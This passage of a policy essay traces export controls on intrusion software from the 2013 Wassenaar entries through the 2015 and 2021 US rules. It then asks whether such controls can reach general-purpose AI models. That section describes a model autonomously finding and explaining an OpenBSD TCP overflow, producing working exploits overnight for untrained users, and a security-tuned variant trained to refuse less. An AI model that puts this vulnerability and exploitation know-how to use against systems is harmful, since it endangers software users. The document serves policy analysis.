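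BIS also ruled out nearly all the usual exceptions, including the one for mass-market software. It promised to look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to contractual partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would review other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

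Under a "policy of presumptive denial", BIS would normally refuse a licence for items that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides inside a system and keeps control of it, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. Applicants would have to describe any such functions, and BIS could ask for the source code.

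BIS admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It also expected to issue broad licences to some users, which would have softened the rule, but companies couldn't base their plans on licences that didn't yet exist.

### Contradictions in the official answers

BIS tried to calm critics by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. It repeated that exploits and malware samples would not need a licence, and that anyone could publish research or present it at an open conference. It also said that the entries did not cover antivirus software. Bratus (2015), a formal comment by Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College, examined each answer and found several that were inconsistent with one another.

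BIS said that a single exploit could be exported without a licence, but that a toolkit was controlled if it was specially designed to generate intrusion software. Bratus pointed out that a toolkit may be little more than a collection of exploits with some simple scripts for adjusting them. A researcher could then send each exploit separately without a licence but need one to send them together.

According to another answer, malware that "only leaves evidence of a successful security breach" was not intrusion software. Researchers usually leave such evidence by making the vulnerable program do something harmless that it normally wouldn't, such as opening the Windows calculator. But the program can do this only by leaving its standard execution path and following outside instructions, which is what the definition describes. Bratus seems right that the answer contradicted the text.

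The rule also drew an awkward distinction between kinds of information. Researchers could freely explain how to search for a vulnerability and what caused it, but they would have needed a licence to export unpublished technical data for creating an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures". According to Bratus, software makers care most about flaws that attackers can still use despite modern protections, so the rule would have controlled the most valuable findings. He also saw a conflict with the presumption of denial, because understanding the cause of an unknown flaw lets someone exploit it. This objection is somewhat overstated, since the presumption concerned applications for items that needed a licence, and BIS had said that information about causes didn't need one.

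BIS said it would presume that a product covered by the new entries was "offensive by design" if it contained rootkits or zero-day exploits, or was programmed to deliver them. The agency was inferring the maker's purpose from a technical feature, so for these products the design-purpose test had in effect become a capability test. Bratus replied that some antivirus programs use the same techniques as rootkits to monitor a system, and may differ from malware only in how people use them.

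The proposal also covered too little. BIS said that it would not control know-how for developing malware designed to damage or destroy systems, because the definition covers only software that takes or changes data or runs instructions supplied from outside. A company selling know-how for purely destructive malware might not have needed a licence under these entries, even though a company selling penetration-testing products to foreign banks would have.

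Human-rights groups that wanted controls on spyware shared some of the researchers' worries. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International said the proposal lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research. Joint comments published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, set out the evidence of abuses by repressive governments and recommended ways for BIS to narrow the rule. Learn Export Compliance reports that some commenters feared victims of an attack would need a licence before giving an infected device to a foreign forensic specialist. BIS's answers suggest that this fear was exaggerated, since the malware on the device would not itself have been controlled.

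### The British reading

The EU adopted the 2013 entries about a year after the Wassenaar decision, so British exporters were already working under them while the United States was still debating them. The UK's Export Control Organisation said in August 2015 guidance, described in iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, that the government did not want to inhibit security research or the sharing of information about it. Unlike BIS, the organisation kept the exemption for mass-market software, so a penetration-testing product that anyone could buy did not need a licence.

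Under the British guidance, a description of an exploit would probably also be exempt if the only outcome it described was opening the calculator. Tom Cross, chief technology officer of the security company Drawbridge Networks, made the same objection as Bratus, that a program that opens the calculator is running external instructions and there is no clear technical line between that and a malicious attack. The British exemption was easy to apply, but it came from the regulator's idea of what was harmless and had little basis in the definition.

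Britain's reading was narrower than the American proposal mainly for widely sold products. Cross noted that specialist penetration-testing tools still needed a licence, even when a company sent them to its own foreign offices. So did research that explained how to defeat protections and run outside instructions. The British reading may have been broader on exploits. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) cites the British notice to support the view that the entries cover transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits. BIS had said that exploits were not controlled, so two governments that had approved the same text could disagree about whether it covered them.

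### What changed in December 2017

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on its proposal. The main criticisms were that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. Some of the criticism concerned BIS's own choices, such as removing the mass-market exception. But the breadth of the entries came from the Wassenaar text, which the United States could not rewrite alone. The government therefore dropped the proposal and negotiated with the other member states in 2016 and 2017. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three significant changes that the member states published in December 2017.

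The new text replaced "operation or delivery of, or communication with" with "command and control, or delivery". "Communication" had been particularly loose. Defenders often run captured malware in a sealed environment to see what it does, and Bratus had warned that this environment was specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. It is much harder to argue that the environment commands and controls the malware. The new text kept "generation", however, so it still covered tools that produce exploits.

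A second change exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption applies to the entries on technology but not to the software tools in 4.D.4.

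The last change exempted software that only provides updates or upgrades, as long as the system's owner or administrator authorises them and the result is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool. This addressed a complaint that the 2013 text could cover programs that repair software that its maker no longer supports.

The member states did not change the definition of intrusion software, and Bromley and Brockmann still find its main terms in the December 2025 list. The states therefore never directly answered the central objection of Bratus and colleagues, that the definition describes ordinary techniques. Most of the relief for researchers depended on why they were sharing information and with whom, which makes the disclosure exemption closer to a user or request test than to a test of design.

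### The 2021 US rule and License Exception ACE

BIS took almost four more years to put the revised entries into US law. It published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay. A legal alert, *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), describes the rule's purpose as curtailing exports of hacking tools to China, Russia and other countries that may use them maliciously.

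The main difference from 2015 is a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets exporters send the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. It has four main limits:

- It does not cover countries that the United States embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism.
- It generally does not cover government bodies, or people acting for them, in a wider group of countries that raise security or weapons concerns or are under a US arms embargo. There are some narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
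- It does not cover private recipients in countries of national-security concern, such as China and Russia, or in countries under an arms embargo. Exceptions apply to US subsidiaries, financial companies, insurers and medical institutions, and to exports for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's, operator's or administrator's permission.

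The last limit adds permission, which the 2013 definition left out. Under the 2021 rule, the words "specially designed" still determine which tools are on the list, but for most exports, the recipient and the intended use determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

The interim rule drew only 12 comments. Some researchers still found the definition of vulnerability disclosure too narrow, because they often share information that isn't about fixing one particular flaw. In the final rule of May 2022, BIS declined to widen the definition and said that many of the activities the researchers mentioned were not controlled anyway. Another commenter warned that exporters would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through private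 individuals.

In the final rule, BIS also added the ban on unauthorised use to the separate licence exception for encryption products. US rules classify many penetration-testing tools as encryption products, so a company could otherwise have avoided the ban by adding encryption to its tool.

Another gap is harder to close because it comes from the decision not to control intrusion software itself. Some programs that run on a victim's device can also command or deliver other intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) say that such a program counts as intrusion software, so the new entries don't cover it. A spyware company could in principle keep more of its product outside those entries by putting it on the target's device, although separate controls on military cyber tools might still apply.

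### One vulnerability report under three texts

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a previously unknown flaw in a German company's program. The researcher has built a tool that generates exploits automatically, and uses it to produce a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates the flaw without doing damage. The exploit, a written explanation of how it works, and the tool are not public, but the researcher wants to send them to the company so that its engineers can test their patch and look for similar flaws.

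| What the researcher sends | 2013 Wassenaar text | 2015 US proposal | 2017 Wassenaar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The explanation | Probably needs a licence | Probably needs a licence | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| The tool | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Needs a licence, but the US exception ACE removes this requirement |

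None of the three texts controls intrusion software itself, so none of them restricts the exploit. BIS confirmed in 2015 that this holds when a researcher privately discloses an exploit to a foreign company.

The 2013 text covers the explanation sent with an exploit if it contains know-how for developing intrusion software. BIS said in 2015 that information accompanying a private disclosure might need a licence, unless the researcher sent it on the understanding that it would become public. Companies often want such information kept private, at least until their customers have installed a patch. A cautious researcher would therefore have sent only the exploit, and the company's engineers would have had to work out the rest themselves. Bratus warned that they might then block that particular exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. The 2017 exemption solves this problem because it covers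 explanations sent to the company responsible for repairing the program, to help it do so.

The tool is covered each time because the researcher specially designed it to generate exploits. Under the 2015 proposal, BIS would have presumed against granting a licence if it decided that the tool supported zero-day exploits, and it would probably have decided that about a tool that had just produced one. The 2017 disclosure exemption does not cover the finished tool because it applies only to know-how. However, the 2022 FAQs say that technology for developing a controlled tool may include source code, so the researcher might be able to send the tool's source code under the exemption. This hardly matters for an export from the United States to a German company, because ACE already allows it.

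If the program's maker were a private company in China, ACE would probably still allow the researcher to send it the tool for vulnerability disclosure. If a Chinese government research institute maintained the program, the researcher could send the exploit and the explanation but would need a licence to send the tool. However, US export rules do not cover published software, so the researcher could put the tool on a public website, where anyone, including the institute, could download it.

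## What the intrusion-software controls did to defensive research

Most objections to the 2013 controls concerned what they could do to security research. There is less evidence of what they did. A few companies changed their plans because of the controls, and many more predicted what would happen if the United States adopted its 2015 proposal. These predictions got most of the attention, but nobody could check them because the broad American rule never took effect. The EU and several other states applied the controls, so their experience is more informative, though less well documented.

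### HP and the Tokyo hacking contest

The clearest case of lost defensive work is HP's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo in November 2015. HP's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, sponsored the Pwn2Own contests. It paid for every bug that contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the software's maker.

In early September, HP announced that ZDI would not hold the Tokyo contest, blaming "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries (quoted in Lemos, 2015, *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*). Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told the news site Threatpost that the company had decided a couple of months earlier, after consulting its legal and compliance experts. Each bug had to go from the researcher to ZDI and then straight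 on to the software's maker, and HP saw "no clear path" to doing that legally at the speed of a live contest. HP could not realistically apply in advance for a licence to export an attack it hadn't seen yet. It had reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal advice about the controls. The contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said the figure was "not a joke", but Timpe would not confirm it.

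The controls drove a defensive programme out of a country, at least for one event, but the damage was limited. Ruiu still meant to hold the contest and was looking for another sponsor, and ZDI still planned to take part in the spring contest in Vancouver. Both Ruiu and Timpe found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's. The two countries had agreed to the same Wassenaar text, which suggests that part of the problem was how Japan applied it. HP described its withdrawal as a decision about legal and business risk, and did not say that Japan had refused it a licence.

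Later accounts exaggerated HP's withdrawal from a contest at a security conference in Japan. In January 2016, *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (Goodwin 2016), Microsoft's submission to Congress, cited HP's statement as the reason the conference itself "was cancelled".

Other reported events are harder to assess. At a congressional hearing that month (transcript in U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017), Cheri McGuire, a vice president of the security company Symantec, said that Symantec was holding up a product release in one country while its lawyers worked out what the local controls required. She also said that other American companies were withdrawing from international research because their lawyers thought it too risky. She did not name the country, the product or the other companies. Both examples are plausible, and as with HP, the companies held back because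 they were unsure what the rules covered.

### What American companies predicted

The forecasts were responses to the rule that the US regulator BIS proposed in May 2015. In one of the largest, a Google lawyer and a member of its Chrome security team wrote that the company would have to request thousands of export licences, and perhaps tens of thousands (Martin and Willis, 2015). Google's engineers work in many countries and discuss vulnerabilities in emails, code reviews, bug trackers and instant messages. Martin and Willis thought the rule could cover all of these, and even some conversations in person.

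McGuire told Abdollah (2016), in *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*, that Symantec normally applied for fewer than two dozen licences a year and had stopped counting the new ones it would need when its estimate reached 1,000. Cisco warned of "significant unintended consequences" for security. Synack, a security company that works with researchers in 35 countries, told Lemos that its business would be untenable if it needed licences to share research with them.

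Microsoft receives over 1,000 vulnerability reports a year. In Goodwin's example, a researcher in Switzerland sends a tip with code that reproduces the flaw, along with the tool used to produce it. An American employee wants to discuss the details with the researcher, asks a Polish colleague in Britain to help, and later passes test code to developers of several nationalities. Each step could require a licence. Goodwin told the U.S. House of Representatives that Microsoft might need three to five licences for each report, or 3,000 to 5,000 a year. Her written testimony gave a more cautious estimate of "hundreds or thousands".

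Microsoft estimated that each application would take six to ten hours to prepare. At ten hours each, its applications would take between 18,000 and 50,000 hours a year, or roughly nine to 25 people working full time. Microsoft could afford this, but a small research firm probably couldn't, even though it would file far fewer applications. The wait for approval would have harmed Microsoft's customers more than the paperwork. Goodwin expected approval to take about 30 days, during which the company might not have been able to confirm that a flaw was real, let alone fix it.

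These numbers probably overestimate what BIS would have required. They assume that nearly every exchange would need its own licence, despite BIS's assurances about exploits, malware samples and the causes of vulnerabilities, and its plan to issue some broad licences. Martin and Willis replied that information about causes could sometimes be controlled despite those assurances. They had a point, because the official answers contradicted the text in places. The estimates therefore reflect how much a cautious company would have felt obliged to ask about, which may be far more than the government would have insisted on.

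At least one of the examples given to Congress also contained mistakes. Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found for a Dutch company. VMware employees in the United States and Canada coordinated the response, and a team in India wrote the patch. Mulholland counted the licences the controls would have required for this work, including one from Poland to the Netherlands and one from the United States to Canada. However, the EU generally lets dual-use goods move freely between its members, and the American proposal exempted Canada.

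The companies had an interest in avoiding regulation, but government officials accepted much of their criticism. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the industry's comments were "in many cases, right on the mark". Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office sends warnings about attacks to more than 300 response teams around the world, said that the kind of delays the companies described would harm national security. These statements carry more weight than the licence counts because they came from the government that had agreed to the controls.

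On 16 December 2015, 126 members of the House, more than a quarter of it, sided with the industry and wrote to National Security Adviser Susan Rice asking the administration to reconsider, according to The Washington Times (2015). The White House replied that keeping intrusion tools from illegitimate users "must not come at the expense of legitimate cybersecurity activities" and promised another round of public comment before any final rule. The Carnegie Endowment commentary reports that by March 2016 the government had proposed that Wassenaar drop the control on know-how for developing intrusion software altogether. The other states agreed only to narrower exemptions. The forecasts were therefore influential even though nobody tested them, and they may have helped to prevent the harm they described.

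### Where the controls applied

The EU's controls took effect at the beginning of 2015. By the hearing a year later, 31 of the 41 Wassenaar states had put the entries into their own law, and Vann Van Diepen of the State Department said most had done so "without apparent controversy". This seems hard to reconcile with the American forecasts, because European companies should have noticed within a year if the text itself made ordinary security work impossible.

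Mulholland answered that the other countries' security industries were too small to suffer. Goodwin said about 80 percent of the world's security companies were American. That could explain some of the lack of complaints, but a smaller industry should still produce a few, and HP had already complained about Japan's rules. Van Diepen's evidence was also weak. He told the U.S. House of Representatives that the government would consult the other states about their experience, so he was mostly relying on not having heard of any trouble.

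VMware's Polish case indicates that the EU controls had not stopped such research, though Mulholland didn't present it that way. VMware had worked with small European research companies to fix such flaws during the previous twelve months, when the controls already applied in Poland and the Netherlands. The researcher may not have needed an individual licence to send the report to the United States. The EU has issued a general export licence that covers the country, according to WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023). Or perhaps the researcher needed a licence and didn't know it. If so, research continued because people didn't follow the rule, and stricter enforcement could have changed that.

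Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, argued in 2015 that most of the alarm about the controls came from misreading them. It said that researchers would not need a licence to look for vulnerabilities, report them or share malware samples, and that the controls did not restrict the development or sale of exploits. British officials had told the group that Britain did not control unknown vulnerabilities, software for jailbreaking iPhones, fuzzers, or products such as the vulnerability scanner Nessus.

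This reply was right about much everyday research, and it is consistent with the lack of reported trouble in Europe. But it relied on officials' stated intentions, and a company's lawyers have to consider what a court or a later official might decide. Privacy International conceded that some penetration-testing products would need licences, and that an exploit might even fall under the entry on know-how. The French exploit seller Vupen maintained that the new rules covered all exploits. Privacy International asked Vupen in writing several times to justify this claim, but it never did, so it is hard to tell whether Vupen was following legal advice or had a commercial reason for making it.

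In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) examined the control lists, the American proposal and the history of export controls on encryption. They concluded that the definition of intrusion software was too vague to show what its drafters wanted to control. In their view, it could cover much of the security industry and of computer science, including vulnerability scanners and fuzzers. This reading is too broad, because the software must also be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and Britain had not controlled fuzzers.

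Ruohonen and Kimppa are more persuasive when they argue that the definition misses some attacks. Many attacks don't, in any clear sense, make a program run instructions from outside. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and the program carries them out much as it would its own. Ruohonen and Kimppa ask what separates these commands from anything else a user enters. They also describe a possible legal conflict, because the payment-card industry's rules require offensive security testing, but the tools for it may need an export licence.

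Ruohonen and Kimppa studied texts and did not count licences, delays or abandoned projects, so their work supports the claim that the controls were ambiguous but can't show how much research was lost. They also say that too little is known about the market for offensive security tools for evidence-based policy. Figures from European licensing offices on how many researchers applied and how long they waited would be better evidence of the controls' effect on research than the American forecasts.

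### Whether the controls reached spyware companies

Some harm to research might be acceptable if the controls had kept spyware from repressive governments. Officials most often named Hacking Team in Italy and FinFisher in Germany as targets of the controls, which affected the two companies quite differently.

Italy had started to restrict Hacking Team before the EU controls applied. In March 2014 Privacy International wrote to the Italian authorities with evidence that governments in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's spyware. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that an Italian ministry then used a catch-all power to make Hacking Team seek permission for every export, and that the company warned its contacts among senior officials that this could destroy it. In April 2015, three months after the EU's list-based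 controls took effect, the ministry gave the company a global licence. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* reports that the licence covered 46 countries, including Egypt, Bahrain, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

That summer, someone broke into Hacking Team's systems and published its customer list, but the ministry left the licence in place. It revoked the licence in 2016. The reason is not known, although the torture and killing of the Italian student Giulio Regeni in Egypt had strained relations between Italy and Egypt. From then on, Hacking Team needed a separate licence for each country except EU members and a few others with trade agreements, but the ministry could still have approved every application.

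Goodwin cited Hacking Team's sales to Ethiopia and Sudan as proof that licensing had failed. Sudan is a doubtful example, because UN investigators were already asking about those sales after a complaint in early 2014, and Hacking Team cancelled the contract. The global licence is better evidence, because for a while it left the company with more freedom under the new controls than it had under the older catch-all. The new controls covered Hacking Team's product, and the company said it was complying with them, so the problem was Italian officials' decision to let it export, not the wording.

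If the prosecutors are right, FinFisher's case is more encouraging for supporters of the controls. According to the Munich prosecutors' account in WorldECR, the new licence requirement posed an "existential threat" to the company's business outside the EU. At the end of January 2015, within weeks of the requirement's introduction, the group allegedly signed a €5.04 million contract to supply spyware, equipment and training to Turkey. The paperwork named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a customs office in Ankara as the customer. Prosecutors say that managers in Munich controlled the deal, the customs office did not exist and the real customer was Turkey's intelligence service.

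FinFisher's spyware, disguised as an app for demonstrators, appeared in the summer of 2017 on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign's website. *Criminal complaint* (2019), filed by four organisations including Reporters Without Borders in Germany and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), accused FinFisher's managers of breaking German export law. Prosecutors opened an investigation in July 2019 and authorised searches of the company's offices in October 2020. After prosecutors seized the companies' accounts, FinFisher stopped doing business and filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR. In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four managers with selling the software without the necessary licences.

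If the allegations are true, the controls did not prevent the sale, and more than four years passed before the authorities began to investigate it. But the company apparently believed it couldn't carry on openly, which suggests the requirement had some effect. The requirement also gave prosecutors an offence they could investigate without having to prove what Turkey did with the software. The outside groups also mattered because they obtained the technical analysis that linked the fake website to FinFisher's product.

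Later action against the spyware company Intellexa relied on other laws. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that a Greek court sentenced four of its executives to eight years in prison, suspended pending appeal, for breaching the confidentiality of telephone calls and illegally accessing information systems. The United States had sanctioned three of them in 2024, but that did not stop the company. The Greek court punished the spying itself, much as Goodwin had recommended when a congressman asked her whether governments should regulate people instead of tools. But the convictions came only after people had been spied on, while an export licence is at least meant to prevent the sale.

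Ruohonen and Kimppa doubt that the Wassenaar controls can stop the spread of such tools, partly because China and Israel are not members. Israel is a weaker example than China because, according to Privacy International, it applied the same rules as soon as Wassenaar announced them in 2013. The Italian case suggests a more immediate limit, since a government that applies the controls can still approve the exports they were written to restrict.

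### How much of the trouble came from the wording

American officials had thought the entries were narrow. Ganzer told the U.S. House of Representatives that the government meant to control purpose-built packages that let an operator take data from a system, or alter it, without the owner's knowledge. But the definition did not mention the owner's knowledge. Kevin Wolf of the Commerce Department said that the department's industry advisers had not objected and that the department expected the entries to affect very few products. Officials realised only later that other people could read the same words and reach "very reasonable" conclusions about how much they covered.

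Failing to consult the right people clearly contributed. McGuire said that, to her knowledge, no cybersecurity company sat on the advisory committees, and that the committees had seen an earlier text. BIS made things worse in 2015 by removing the usual exceptions. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Hoffman, a trade-press reporter, that the Wassenaar language was "less troubling" than the American proposal for applying it. Symantec, Microsoft and VMware disagreed and wanted the Wassenaar text renegotiated. The companies were probably right on this point, because HP had left Tokyo over another country's rules, which no change to the American proposal could have fixed.

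Still, the episode is poor evidence against design-purpose tests in general. The drafters chose a technical purpose, getting past a computer's protections, that attackers and penetration testers share. Bratus and colleagues had proposed a test based on taking data without permission. That test also depended on what software was designed to do, but it would not have covered most research tools.

The French entry on network monitoring also used a design test, but it added its long list of required features and caused much less trouble. According to Privacy International, BIS expected it to cover only five or six systems. The narrow scope made the entry much less of a burden on ordinary companies, but the list also made it easier to evade, since a seller could escape it by leaving out one of the required features.

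## Why general-purpose models escape a design-purpose test

The Wassenaar controls covered defenders' tools because attackers and penetration testers design software for the same technical purpose. General-purpose AI models pose a different problem because a developer can build one that can break into computers without designing it for any security purpose. A design-purpose test would not cover such a model.

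### How hacking ability can arise unsought

Mythos Preview searched for vulnerabilities much as a programmer looks for ordinary bugs. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short instruction to find a flaw. Typically it read the code, guessed where something might go wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it reported a flaw or gave up. To save effort, the team first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs.

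In this way the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers that exchange data over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, number the data they send so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the acknowledged data. When an acknowledgement arrives, the system deletes any gap the acknowledgement fills and may add a new gap at the end of the list. If one acknowledgement deletes the only gap and adds a new one, OpenBSD tries to write to a place in memory that doesn't exist, and the machine crashes. This should be impossible, because the acknowledged range would have to start both at or below the start of the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far.

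Mythos Preview found a number that passes both checks. OpenBSD compares two 32-bit numbers *a* and *b* by checking whether *a* − *b* is negative, which works only while they are within 2³¹ of each other. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could therefore place the start about 2³¹ away, where both subtractions overflow and give the wrong sign. The search that found this flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

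All of this requires close reading of code, careful reasoning about conditions that seem to exclude each other, and the persistence to keep testing without help, but no training in attack methods. AI developers train models for all three abilities because customers want models that can write and repair software.

Turning a flaw into an exploit takes more specialist knowledge, but developers don't have to supply that deliberately either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the training data included public information from the internet, where security researchers publish detailed accounts of their attacks. Users don't need the knowledge themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

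### The gains over Claude Opus 4.6

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they call a "downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made it better at patching vulnerabilities. One way to assess this account is to compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on general and security tests. The ExploitGym figures come from Cheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Anthropic's other publications on the model.

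| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Solve real problems in maintained software | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for a US mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| GraphWalks | Trace links through a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% |
| CyberGym | Find known vulnerabilities from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Write exploits for known flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
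| ExploitGym | Write exploits for 898 known flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 |

General skills improved a great deal, as they must have if Anthropic's explanation is right, but exploit writing improved far more than anything else. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Opus 4.6 produced one crash at the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level by taking full control of ten fully patched programs.

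The Firefox result is narrower than it looks. Testers removed some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, and gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs. When the testers took those two out, Mythos Preview still did better than older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

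A moderate improvement in general skill could still produce a jump like this, because an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes about 3% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. These numbers are made up and real steps aren't independent, but the test results fit the pattern. ExploitBench scores partial progress towards an exploit in Chrome's code engine. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested on it could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably go on to escape the engine's own sandbox.

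Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Anthropic would have used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Beren argues that hacking suits this method well because a computer can easily check whether an attack succeeded, there is plenty of software to practise on, and Anthropic already had test environments from its safety evaluations. In Beren's experience, a sudden leap in one skill usually comes from targeted training.

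Beren had no inside information and calls the post highly speculative. Beren also writes that Anthropic never explicitly stated where the abilities came from, although Carlini and colleagues had done so four days earlier. The olympiad score also more than doubled, so the leap wasn't confined to hacking. Still, "did not explicitly train" doesn't rule out relevant training, since coding exercises can include security bugs without anyone calling them cyber training. If Beren is right, a design-purpose test might have worked on Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's records would include attack exercises.

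Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is better evidence that general training is enough to produce cyber capability. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training both this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On a newer version of the open-source test, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8, but it completed only 4 full exploits to Mythos 5's 13. On Firefox, it wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5.

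Without any cyber training, by Anthropic's account, one generation of general progress multiplied the number of Firefox exploits by six. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come from different training or from a difference in general ability, and the scores don't show which. Anthropic also had a reason to play down any cyber training, since the US government had restricted two of its models the month before. Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5, but such tests don't show how a model acquired its abilities.

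ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training an earlier model, Opus 4.7. That model was less capable than Mythos Preview, but it could still do some hacking. In a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to break into one of the contracts. A regulator who examined Anthropic's intentions would have found an attempt to make Opus 4.7 worse at hacking.

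### Models tuned for security work

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a much easier case for a design-purpose test. OpenAI calls it "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities", meaning that it trained its general model further on a narrower field. OpenAI made the purpose clear in the announcement and the name, so nobody needs to search its records for it. But this also means the test is most reliable for developers who openly build tools for defenders.

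In the same announcement, OpenAI predicted that the abilities of future models would "rapidly exceed even the best purpose-built models of today". About three weeks later, it released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of its next general model, GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the variant mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that some people considered GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A rule for models designed for security work would have covered GPT-5.5-Cyber but not GPT-5.5, which had about the same ability.

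A supporter of the rule could fairly argue that willingness matters as well as ability, which makes it reasonable to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber. In OpenAI's own example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used set of web-programming tools, while GPT-5.5-Cyber even built a procedure for using one against a live target. But GPT-5.5 also wrote the exploit once OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for a vetted customer. The general model already had the ability, so a thief who copied its weights would not need GPT-5.5-Cyber.

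Developers can also train a general-purpose model specifically in security skills. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a model for writing software and for office work such as slides and spreadsheets, but also says it is the first the company "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model scored 77.6% on practice hacking challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A design-purpose test that requires security to be the main purpose would not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI trained this ability deliberately. A test that counts any deliberate security training would cover it, but could soon cover most serious coding models too, because good code has to be hard to break into.

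### Five cases under two wordings

The table compares these cases under the Wassenaar software entry, which covers software "specially designed or modified" for generating intrusion software. This matters for AI models because they can write exploits. The Wassenaar column reads the undefined phrase in its ordinary sense, as referring to the maker's purpose. The US column uses the American definition, which starts from an item's properties. Both columns treat model weights as software, and the answers are readings of the published wording, not official rulings.

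| Item | Wassenaar wording | US definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probably not covered | Arguable, probably not covered |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Covered only if the tuning was meant to help it write exploits | More likely covered than Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably not covered, with the same answer for both | Arguable, with the same answer for both |
| An open-weight general model | Not covered | Not covered |
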